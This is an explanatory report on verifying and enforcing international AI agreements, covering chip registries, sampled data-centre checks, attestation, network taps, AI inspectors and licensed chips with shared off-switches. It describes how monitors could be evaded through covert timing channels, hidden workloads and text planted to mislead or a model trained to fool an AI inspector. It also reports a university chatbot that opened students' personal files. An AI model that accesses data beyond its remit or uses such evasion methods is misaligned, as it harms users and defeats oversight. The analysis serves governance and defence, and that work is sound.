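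A registry works best for chips that have not yet been made. It cannot reveal unregistered chips, and many existing chips lack the security features needed for reliable location checks. If governments began registering chips before agreeing on any limits, fewer would be missing from the registry when an agreement started.

### Spies and whistleblowers

Human sources can reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. They can also explain its purpose, which is usually unclear from satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors as methods that states could use within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the records of data centre suppliers, since a secret site needs many specialised components besides chips.

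Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 92 percent. With 20 people, it is under 10 percent. Parshall estimates that a project with 130 small sites might employ only one or two full-time technicians. However, electricians, internet providers and building owners might also notice something.

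Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers. Employees of a secret project would have little reason to trust a promise of protection made by the government running it. They would need a way to reach foreign inspectors without going through that government, and probably a safe place abroad for their families. Even then, the chance of an employee speaking up would depend heavily on the country. Reporting an American project would be easier than reporting a Chinese one because, as Arnold describes, China has more domestic surveillance.

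A rival could invent a whistleblower to gain access to a sensitive site, so inspectors would want a second source, such as an unexplained electricity load or a gap in the chip registry, before they demanded entry. Combining methods also makes real projects harder to hide. A government can forge its electricity records or bury a building, but it would find it much harder to make the records, satellite images, chip accounts and staff testimony all fit the same false story.

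### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have also had to look for undeclared projects. Under the main nonproliferation agreements, states declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Iraq, for example, came close to developing a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Many governments then accepted additional rules that made it easier for the IAEA to investigate suspect sites. The agency relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services to find those sites, so spying has remained important alongside inspections.

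Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest nuclear verification systems. This is encouraging but does not prove that they are reliable, because only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in several ways. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Unlike a stockpile of plutonium, a large group of working chips draws power continuously, and each chip can respond to an identity check.

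Millions of AI chips are already in private hands and have ordinary commercial uses, so finding one proves little. Unlike plutonium, chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. Developers can also link chips in different cities over a network. Most importantly, the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same. An inspection system that could find the first secret project might therefore miss smaller ones a few years later.

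Baker advises starting with a limited system that has the legal authority to expand quickly. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. For AI, states could begin by registering new chips and exchanging lists of their largest data centres. They could also agree in advance on how either side could request a visit to a site missing from the other's list.

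## Can inspectors check a data centre without learning its secrets?

Inspectors could probably check what a declared data centre is doing without seeing its models or code, but nobody has yet shown that this works against a government determined to cheat. Researchers have made good progress on the calculations involved, though much of the equipment and security needed to support them is still missing. In 2026, engineers were assembling the first complete systems on a few servers at a time.

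A declared site is a data centre whose existence and use a state has reported to the other parties. Its owner might claim that the site runs finished models but trains no new ones, or that its model has passed certain tests. Rivals would most want assurance that nobody is using the site for an intelligence recursion. They can't establish that from satellites or the total FLOP used, so inspectors would need evidence of what the models were working on.

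That evidence sits alongside the model weights, training data, research code and customer conversations that the owner wants to protect. An inspector from a rival state may also be there to steal them.

### How a check would work

The most detailed public design is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI. The design assumes that the owner and the inspectors each work for a hostile government with the best hackers in the world.

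The design relies on hashes, which are short strings calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data. An owner can therefore hand over a hash to commit to a record without revealing it.

1. The owner declares what the chips are doing, for example which model answered which requests.
2. Devices on the site's cables calculate hashes of the traffic and send them to the inspectors. The owner keeps the traffic itself and confirms that the devices sent out correct hashes and nothing else.
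3. At any later time, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
4. The owner feeds the matching data into a sealed computing facility at the site.
5. Inside it, one computer that the owner trusts and another that the inspectors trust each confirm that the data match the hashes. They then re-run the work and compare the result with the recorded output.
6. Both computers test whether the work was allowed, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
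7. If the computers agree, the facility releases a verdict. Normally this says only that the sampled hashes raised no problem.

The owner can't tailor the records to the inspection, because the inspectors already hold the hashes when they choose their sample. The inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so false records would have to escape detection by programs that don't exist yet.

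*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called it "a tall order" to build a data centre that both sides trusted to re-run secret work. Under Cankaya's proposal, neither side has to trust the other's computer. The inspectors' computer has access to the owner's secrets, but the owner monitors every cable that leaves the sealed facility. Both sides need to trust only a few simple optical parts, which they can take apart.

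A check can also fail. If the owner can't produce data that match a hash, the owner has broken the rules. If the re-run gives a different output, the declaration may have been false, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the two computers give different results, the check gives no verdict and an investigation starts. Even then, a computer could be rigged to cause the mismatch as a signal, passing a single yes or no to its own government. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on how many such faults to tolerate.

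Accidental errors may be the bigger problem. Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of workloads a day. If one in a million checks on compliant workloads went wrong, two million such checks a day would produce about two false alarms daily. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing them all as errors would give cheats an excuse. Cankaya proposes that governments measure the usual error rate in trials and agree on a series of further disclosures to establish whether an alarm came from a fault or from fraud, but nobody has written that procedure.

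### How many checks are enough

As with the audits of registered chips, inspectors need surprisingly few checks. If a share p of the recorded work is illicit, and they examine n records at random, their chance of finding at least one illicit record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1 percent and n at 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million. The table applies the formula to a site with 100,000 H100 chips, using the training times from the earlier estimates of hidden sites.

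| Share of work that is illicit | Equivalent number of chips | Time for a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9.5 months | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8 years | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 79 years | About 3,000 |

A few hundred checks would therefore catch a secret training run long before it finished. Making 300 checks over four and a half months means about two a day. Inspectors who wanted the same confidence within a week would need to make 43 a day.

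The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every illicit record they draw. If they recognised only half of the illicit records they drew, they would need about 600 checks in the 1 percent case. Inspectors should also sample equal slices of chip time instead of jobs, because a secret training run might use a tenth of a site's computing power but appear in the log as one job among millions.

Sampling suits this problem because a state that signs an agreement and cheats on it wants to stay hidden. Cankaya calls such a state a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography. Unlike an open attacker, which can keep trying after failed attempts, a covert adversary has to avoid being caught even once.

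### Gaps in the records

These calculations cover only recorded work. Suppose illicit work takes up 1 percent of a site's activity, and the owner keeps nine-tenths of it out of the records. Illicit work is then about 0.1 percent of what inspectors can sample, and 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding any. If the owner keeps all of it out, the chance is zero, even if the inspectors examine every record.

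Companies' existing logs would be a poor starting point for inspectors. Anna August, an AI auditor, asks each new client for records of AI behaving in ways it shouldn't, and reports in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that most have none. At one university, a chatbot meant for general questions had been opening students' personal files. The engineers noticed and fixed the problem but kept no record of it, because no rule required one. A government with something to hide could exploit such gaps, so the regime's records have to come from devices that log everything automatically.

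Inspectors can also look for undeclared work by comparing the work they have verified with the total the chips could have done. Running 100,000 chips for 30 days gives 72 million chip-hours. If verified jobs account for 90 percent of them, 7.2 million chip-hours are unexplained, which is equivalent to 10,000 chips running all month. Idle and broken chips will account for some of that gap. An owner could also hide other work by exaggerating how long the legitimate jobs took. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists calculating how long an efficiently run job should take, and how much power it should draw, as an unsolved research problem.

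Power meters offer a separate estimate of how hard the chips are working, but they are not yet very exact. Lucid Computing, a start-up building a test system for such checks, aims for an error of no more than 10 percent. At a 100,000-chip site, a cheat who stayed within that margin could hide work equivalent to that of 10,000 chips. For large violations, error in measuring total activity therefore limits inspectors much more than sample size does.

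### Chip attestation

Attestation, in which chips sign statements of what software they have loaded, could provide part of the record. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the process. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the software loads, the chip hashes each layer and signs the list of hashes. An inspector compares the list with the hashes of the approved software. The inspector's request includes a fresh random number, which prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

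This technology is already in commercial processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which each computer has to prove its condition when it starts and again about every 72 minutes. The proof includes a signed report that its Nvidia chips are genuine and encrypting their memory. If any part fails, the network immediately marks the computer offline. That protects the network's customers, but it would do little to restrain a state, which might keep running the computer anyway.

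Attestation also shows which program is running, but not whether it is harmless. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that software in a protected environment can still send data over the network or write it to a disk. Inspectors would have to study how the approved software behaves as well as confirm that it is running.

The larger obstacle between rival states is trusting the chips' manufacturer. China would have to believe that no American agency had obtained Nvidia's keys or tampered with its designs, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei and Chinese agencies. Neither could confirm this by examining the chips. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon during manufacture. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope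 would have had great difficulty finding the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a more optimistic assessment, concluding that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, although owners might first have to replace many of their chips. Owners would have another reason for caution if the same features let outsiders disable chips remotely. Attestation currently works well for customers who trust the chip's maker, but its use between rival governments is only a proposal.

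### Monitoring network traffic

Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, can be added to chips already in place, so they don't depend on the chips' makers. The simplest kind joins two glass fibres so that some of the light crosses from one into the other. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. More capable taps already work at very high speeds in automated stock trading, including at the German stock exchange.

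The cost depends on where the taps go. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to its cost, or under $10 million for a $100 billion site. Tapping the much faster optical links between its chips would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, or $200 million to $1.5 billion. Taps on the external links capture instructions going in and results coming out, while taps on the internal links capture the exchanges that let thousands of chips train one model. There is so much internal traffic that inspectors would probably have to sample it. The shortest links are often copper, which is harder to tap than optical fibre, and Cankaya expects suitable equipment to take at least a year to reach production.

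An owner could still smuggle information past a tap by encoding it in the gaps between data packets or in spare fields in their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that sends each packet on with new timing and fills the spare fields with random numbers. The two sides generate these numbers together by a kind of digital coin toss, so neither can choose them. The inspectors' devices might also hide information in the hashes they send home. The owner therefore receives those signals and re-sends them with its own equipment, while the inspectors check a copy to make sure the owner changed nothing.

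So far the gateway is a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

Even a perfect gateway would stop only the results of secret work from leaving, not the work itself. Nor would it restrict what someone could hide in the ordinary requests that customers send in. A secret training run is useless to its owner until the model gets out, but a recursion aimed at superintelligence could go on for months inside the building with hardly any outside contact, and loss of control could begin there too. That is why taps on the links between chips would be worth their higher cost.

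All of these devices still need guards, because someone could carry out a disk or run an extra cable around the tap. Cankaya proposes that the two sides continuously monitor who enters and what they touch, and install sensors to detect suspicious radio and sound signals. Inspection teams would include people from different backgrounds, who would watch each other.

### Re-running the work

A model can give slightly different answers to the same question even when nobody has cheated. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, which is sometimes enough to change the model's next word. If inspectors allowed for too much variation, someone could cheat without being detected.

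Researchers have made the most progress here. *DiFR* (2025) replays a model's answer using the original run's random choices, and its tests detected even subtle changes to how the model had run. The experiments left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a faster method draft text for it to check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced models' outputs down to the last bit by emulating one type of Nvidia chip on another. This makes rounding errors useful evidence of which hardware and software produced an answer. The method needs a good record of the original setup, and it fails if the software uses certain operations whose order varies unpredictably.

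Both methods check models in use, and neither re-runs training. They could be enough for a site that claims only to run finished models, because secret training would not reproduce the declared answers. Inspectors would need further tools for a site that is allowed to train models.

Billy Perrigo's August 2026 TIME article, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers building this technology, apparently including the hardware firm Amodo. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on ways to analyse power use and to wipe a computer's memory.

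Lucid Computing is preparing a tougher trial on live workloads. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid's monitoring system will check attestations, power readings and network data against a signed list of declared jobs. Specialists at the institute will try to defeat it by faking attestations, falsifying power readings and sending data out by hidden routes. Lucid won't see their plans beforehand, and the two sides agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

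The trial is more informative than most demonstrations because Lucid Computing published its failures. Lucid says that the system is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also reports the findings of Amodo, which assessed the whole field. Amodo judged work on the security of re-run computers, the installation of taps and physical audits to be off track, and found that nobody had begun hostile testing of re-run systems. Lucid hopes to close some of these gaps within 18 months. If AI companies come close to a full recursion before then, governments would have to rely on cruder methods.

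### AI inspectors

An AI inspector would read everything at a site and report only the answer to an agreed question. Engineers could in principle wipe its memory once it had answered, which is impossible with a human inspector. Cankaya's sealed facility includes such agents to judge what a piece of work was for, because it is difficult to write a fixed rule for this. An AI that read all of a company's research requests could also estimate how much of the work went ahead without human direction, which might help with the red line that outsiders find hardest to observe.

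A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so no realistic number of answers could leak it. Smaller secrets are easier to leak, because twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. That might be enough to identify the training method behind a company's lead. The parties would have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

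The states would also have to agree on which AI model to use as the inspector. A government could train a model to overlook its own violations or to raise false alarms about a rival's work. A data centre's owner could plant text in its files to mislead the model. Each side could supply its own inspector, with only matching verdicts released. Neither side could then issue a false verdict alone, but either could block every accusation against itself by rigging its inspector. Someone would have to investigate each disagreement, which would probably mean showing a human more than either side had planned.

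Researchers have built some of the parts needed for such an inspection. *Double Blind Evals* presents protected computing designed for AI safety audits in which each side has something to hide. Each participant can check the software before handing over any data. But an AI inspector that two rival governments would accept is still only a proposal.

Some advocates of a slowdown think simpler methods would be enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could direct a company's own AI agents, or outside ones, to search its data for possible violations. Human inspectors would work beside the company's staff, question them and examine the hardware. These inspections could start soon and would make a secret training run extremely difficult, but they would also expose much of what the company knows. A government might accept that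 from its own regulator or a close ally, but would be unlikely to accept it from its main rival.

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any expertise, is more cautious. It says that if governments agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. Better tools would let them switch the data centres back on. This seems a fair description of the stakes, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is shut down without learning any secrets, and they need the elaborate methods only if states want to keep using their chips.

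### Assurance and espionage

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy.

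Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could live with, and that neither came from a scientist. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and how to word the treaty, and they never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required visits.

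Daley relates this to an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. The two sides can agree only if the least access that would satisfy the inspecting side is no more than the most that the inspected side would tolerate. In 1963, the inspecting side required at least seven visits, and the inspected side would tolerate at most three.

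Daley argues that better technology can fail to close such a gap, because better analysis extracts more information of every kind from the same data. A program that can tell from a site's power readings whether the site is training a model may also reveal how efficient the training method is. Better analysis therefore lowers a, since inspectors need less access for the same assurance, but it also lowers b, since each visit or reading gives more away. If a had fallen from seven to four and b from three to two, the two governments would still have had no agreement. Daley adds that domestic opponents can cite any remaining doubt to demand more access, which raises a again.

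His argument applies most strongly to raw data that leave the site, such as power readings and detailed logs. It applies less to Cankaya's design, where better software could raise assurance without much more leakage, because it would run inside the sealed facility and the inspectors' government would still receive only hashes and verdicts. This holds only if the facility is as secure as its designers hope. Until hostile testing shows that it is, a cautious government would set b assuming it is not.

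Part of this trade-off would change if states deliberately kept their data centres vulnerable to attack. Coe and Vaynman argue that states resist inspection partly because visitors may learn how to attack them. An inspector who learned the layout of a cooling system would do little extra harm if the owner had already largely given up protecting the site from attack. The theft of weights and research methods would still do as much harm as before. Inspectors could therefore have fairly free access to buildings and power equipment, with much stricter limits around the computers.

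Daley gives the example of a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, without capping anything. Even this requires both countries to value the warning they would get of each other's runs. A country that expected to keep its lead would have little reason to warn its rival.

States have agreed to be observed before. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty, which Hendrycks cites as a precedent, allows its members to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs. The members limited how sharp the photographs could be to reduce the risk of spying, and any member could obtain copies. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. An AI agreement could similarly limit how precise the power meters at a declared site were. States would have to review that limit often, because next year's software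 might make it possible to extract more information from the same readings.

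## How would a jointly controlled off-switch work?

A joint off-switch could be an agreed order that each state carries out at home, a team of foreign or international staff with physical control over a data centre's power or network, or a chip that runs only while it holds a valid licence. Licensed chips would be the hardest for a cheating government to override, but they would take years to design, make and install. States could set up the other two much sooner, but would have to rely more on the good faith of the country where the data centre stands. No rival states have a joint off-switch of any kind today.

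### Orders and foreign staff

Under the first design, states would agree in advance on what justifies a stop and who may call one. Each government would then order its own companies to comply. Belfield describes much of the national system this would need. Regulators would halt training runs that broke the rules and could punish the companies and data centres responsible, while an international agency monitored the regulators. This design needs no new hardware and covers every chip in a country, whoever made it.

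However, the government that has to carry out the order may be the one its rivals suspect. An agreed order would probably work against a company that defied its own government. It might also work if a government feared losing control of its AI and wanted everyone to stop together. It would do little against a government deliberately seeking dominance. Rivals might see that government ignore the order, but their only direct remedy would again be sabotage.

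States could instead put their own people at the switch. A data centre's main power supply could run through a locked room guarded by inspectors from several countries, or its outside network cables could run through equipment that the inspectors control. Cutting the network would be less disruptive than cutting the power, which stops any chip, but it would not stop a recursion inside the building. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, states would gather their AI chips into fewer places, which would leave fewer rooms to guard.

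The host government's police could still remove the inspectors, so the inspectors would serve partly to warn other states. Expelling them would show everyone that the government meant to continue, much more clearly than a satellite image or a disputed measurement could. But few governments would want foreigners to control the electricity supply of their most valuable industry. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only the technical feasibility of enforcement methods and leave out such questions of sovereignty. Lawsuits and backup generators could also delay a shutdown under either design.

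### From guards to locks

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it began to station nuclear weapons with its allies' forces but wanted to keep control of them. One solution was dual-key control. Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles until 1963. A British officer had to start the launch and an American officer had to arm the warhead with a separate key, so either government could prevent a launch by doing nothing.

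American control was much weaker in other places. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered that nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces be fitted with permissive action links, which are coded locks inside the weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. With these locks, anyone who overpowered the sentry could not readily use the bomb.

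This history is a good argument for building the lock into the device. It is weaker evidence that rivals could share control of a lock, because the United States shared control with allies and kept the codes itself. Nuclear weapons are also kept in storage or on alert, so a lock that wrongly stays shut does no harm unless there is a war. Data centres run continuously, so their customers would notice a faulty lock at once.

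### Chips that run on a licence

The best-known proposal for locking AI chips is *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Every high-performance data centre chip would carry a security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, was genuine and up to date. It could also require a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, and would block the chip if either check failed. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce American export controls and saw international agreements as a later use.

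Commercial chips already had many of the necessary features, but their makers had generally not designed them to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. The engineer James Petrie proposed a quicker approach in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024). A firmware update might add licensing to existing chips such as Nvidia's H100 within a year, although physical attacks could defeat it.

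Researchers then looked for ways to make a licence more selective. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* suggested requiring one only for computations of a certain size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) develops the idea. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would check what the chip was doing and could enforce a set of rules. The power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The rules could block a chip from joining a huge training run but let it continue to serve a hospital, so a stop would do much less harm to civilians. Early versions might be limited to simpler rules and weaker security.

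Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, returns to a plain on-off lock but makes it much harder to break. He would scatter thousands of small security blocks across each chip and give each block control of some simple but essential function, such as sending data left or right. A licence would work like this:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and keeps its function switched off.
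2. Each block generates a new random number. The chip's owner sends these numbers to the authorisers.
3. If the authorisers approve, they sign the numbers with a secret key. The signed reply is the licence.
4. Each block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed number of operations to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block switches its function off again.

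As with attestation, the random numbers prevent the owner from reusing an old licence. To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of the area of an H100.

Petrie's main concern is a well-funded group that secretly tries to unlock 10,000 or more chips. He treats a government with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious threat, and acknowledges that it might have helped design or make them. In a managed regime, such a government is the opponent that matters. The design could also worry an honest owner, because it requires sending out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which look just like encrypted secrets. That is too little data to hold a model.

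### How fast a licence runs out

Petrie's lock uses a licence that runs out, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. The licence lapses without a signal, but the chip keeps working until its allowance is gone.

If 100,000 H100s run at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, a week's allowance is about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a quarter of a training run of 10²⁶. An owner who knew the next licence would not come could use this compute for whatever mattered most. An owner could also leave chips idle and save up licences, unless the design capped each block's allowance. Daily licences would cut the allowance to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a short network failure could then stop a compliant data centre. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even couriers as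 a backup.

The authorisers could also use the allowance as a budget. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), each chip gets a fixed amount of computation, and a training run above a certain scale needs outside approval again before it can finish. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes the option of letting a chip continue at reduced capacity after its licence expires, which could keep some public services going.

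None of this helps with chips that companies have already installed. Petrie warns that new hardware usually takes years to design and make, and longer to displace the old. He cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. If that pace continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide half of the total computing power after 10 months and an eighth after 30. But the old chips would still be as powerful as they were, so states would have to guard or dismantle them.

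### Sharing the keys

If one government held the secret key, it alone would control the switch. To share control, states can require any k of n key holders to act together. In the simplest version, each security block contains the public keys of all n holders and accepts a licence only if at least k holders have signed it.

Another method splits a secret key into pieces. Suppose any two of five holders should be able to use it. The key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on that line. One holder alone learns nothing about the height, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere, but any two holders can combine their points to find the line. If three holders have to act together, a parabola is used instead. But with basic key-splitting, someone has to assemble the whole key to use it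 and could copy it, so rival governments would probably prefer separate signatures.

Holders might have to approve either a stop or continued use. If k of n holders must sign each renewal, then n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. With five holders, one refusal stops the chips if all five must sign, and three refusals stop them if three must sign. Launching a Thor missile likewise required both holders' keys, so either holder could prevent it.

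Suppose that five holders decide independently, and that each has a 2 percent chance a year of wrongly triggering a stop, through error or malice, and an 80 percent chance of agreeing to a justified one.

| Holders needed to stop the chips | Signatures needed to renew the licence | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance that a justified stop succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
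| 2 | 4 | 0.4% | 99% |
| 3 | 3 | Under 0.01% | 94% |
| 4 | 2 | Close to zero | 74% |
| 5 | 1 | Close to zero | 33% |

If any one holder can stop the chips, the chance of a wrongful stop is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent a year. If all five must agree, a justified stop succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Requiring two, three or four holders to agree makes wrongful stops much less likely than under the first rule, and justified stops much more likely to succeed than under the second. The table slightly overstates the risk of wrongful stops under these intermediate rules, because it treats two mistakes in the same year as if they happened at the same time.

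### What happens when a holder is silent

If three of five holders must sign to renew the chips' licence, three can stop the chips by refusing to sign, the same number needed in a majority vote to stop them. The two schemes differ when a holder doesn't respond, which counts towards stopping the chips under a licence but towards keeping them running under a vote.

Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable because of a cyberattack, a political crisis at home or a broken link. A three-of-five vote then succeeds in 86 percent of justified cases instead of 94 percent. With a licence, the success rate rises to 96 percent because unreachable holders are counted as refusing, so an attacker who wanted to keep a dangerous project going would gain nothing by cutting them off.

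This arrangement can shut the chips down by accident, even when every holder means to renew. Each week there is about a 0.9 percent chance that three or more holders can't be reached, which gives a 36 percent chance of at least one accidental shutdown a year. If licences lasted two weeks and the holders renewed them weekly, an accidental shutdown would require two failed renewals in a row. The yearly chance would drop to about 0.4 percent, but a refusal could take up to two weeks to take effect. By that time the 100,000 chips could have completed almost half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

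OpenAI uses a stop-by-default rule internally. According to Axios, when the company's monitoring system flags an AI agent's activity as dangerous, staff must pause it unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is sensible for one company's agents, but two governments would find it harder to accept for whole data centres, since each would worry that the other might raise false alarms on purpose.

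### Votes that follow alliances

The figures in the table assume that holders vote independently, which governments in an alliance often don't. Suppose a stop takes three of five votes, and three of the holders belong to one alliance and always vote together. If the alliance has a 2 percent chance a year of wrongly voting to stop someone else's project, the chance of a wrongful stop is also 2 percent a year, about 260 times what it would be under independent voting.

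The alliance interferes more with justified stops. If the dangerous project belongs to an alliance member, its partners might agree to stop it only 10 percent of the time. The other two holders cannot reach three votes without them, so the chance of stopping the project falls from 94 percent to 10 percent.

Other voting rules create different problems. If a stop needs votes from both sides, neither can use the switch to attack the other, but the accused side can veto a stop. If two votes are enough, two allied outsiders can halt any project they dislike. States could also give each side two keys and a neutral country the fifth. Under a three-vote rule, the neutral country would decide every case on which the two sides disagreed, and both would put it under intense pressure. Choosing keyholders that could withstand such pressure matters more than the exact voting threshold.

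States could reduce the temptation to stop a rival for advantage by making the switch stop the largest AI projects on both sides at once. A government that used it would then have to halt its own work too. This would restrain the leading state more than the one behind it, which would have less to lose from a general stop.

### The backdoor objection

In an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors (ways into a system that bypass its owner's control) and should never have them. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit.

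Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in 1993. Officials could decrypt its messages with a key split between two federal agencies. A year later, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that people could use the chip's encryption and still prevent the government from decrypting their messages. Few customers bought the chip. Customers had little reason to see two agencies of one government as a check on each other, which suggests that shared keys do not create trust by themselves.

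Supporters of licensing reply that an openly documented lock is not a backdoor. CNAS says that on-chip controls don't require secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. CNAS (2024) later cited Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of a hardware control that benefits customers. This security module in iPhones and MacBooks helps deter theft by allowing only legitimate operating systems to run.

An intruder would also gain less from Petrie's lock than Reber's warning implies. The chip stores only a public key, so an attacker who takes it apart finds no secret. The owner can take the chip's random numbers to the authorisers and bring back the licences, so the authorisers need no direct connection to the chip. Someone who stole the signing keys could keep chips running without permission, but could not use them to read a company's data.

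Sabotage is the greater worry, because someone who destroyed the signing keys would eventually shut down every chip that relied on them. Sharing the keys among several holders helps, but for a fixed number of keys, making theft harder makes sabotage easier. If renewal takes k of n signatures, a thief has to steal k keys to forge a licence, while a saboteur has to destroy n − k + 1 to block renewal. If four of five holders must sign, for example, a thief needs four keys but a saboteur needs only two. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, which would make sabotage harder, though each copy would also need guarding. He also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from any single theft.

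The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the broader concern that security mechanisms could introduce weaknesses. Petrie concedes that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work. A customer also could not be sure that the published lock was the only one in the chip. Petrie would take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips, but this might miss the chemical tampering that researchers have demonstrated. Reber's objection is therefore serious when the customer distrusts the lock's manufacturer, even if the published design is sound.

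### Leverage between rivals

Even a perfectly secure switch would give its holders power over whoever depended on the chips. A government that could refuse to renew a rival's licences might demand trade concessions as well as an end to a dangerous project. That worry was already affecting chip sales in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained backdoors. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claims that the technology for remote shutdown was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and Reber's post followed within days.

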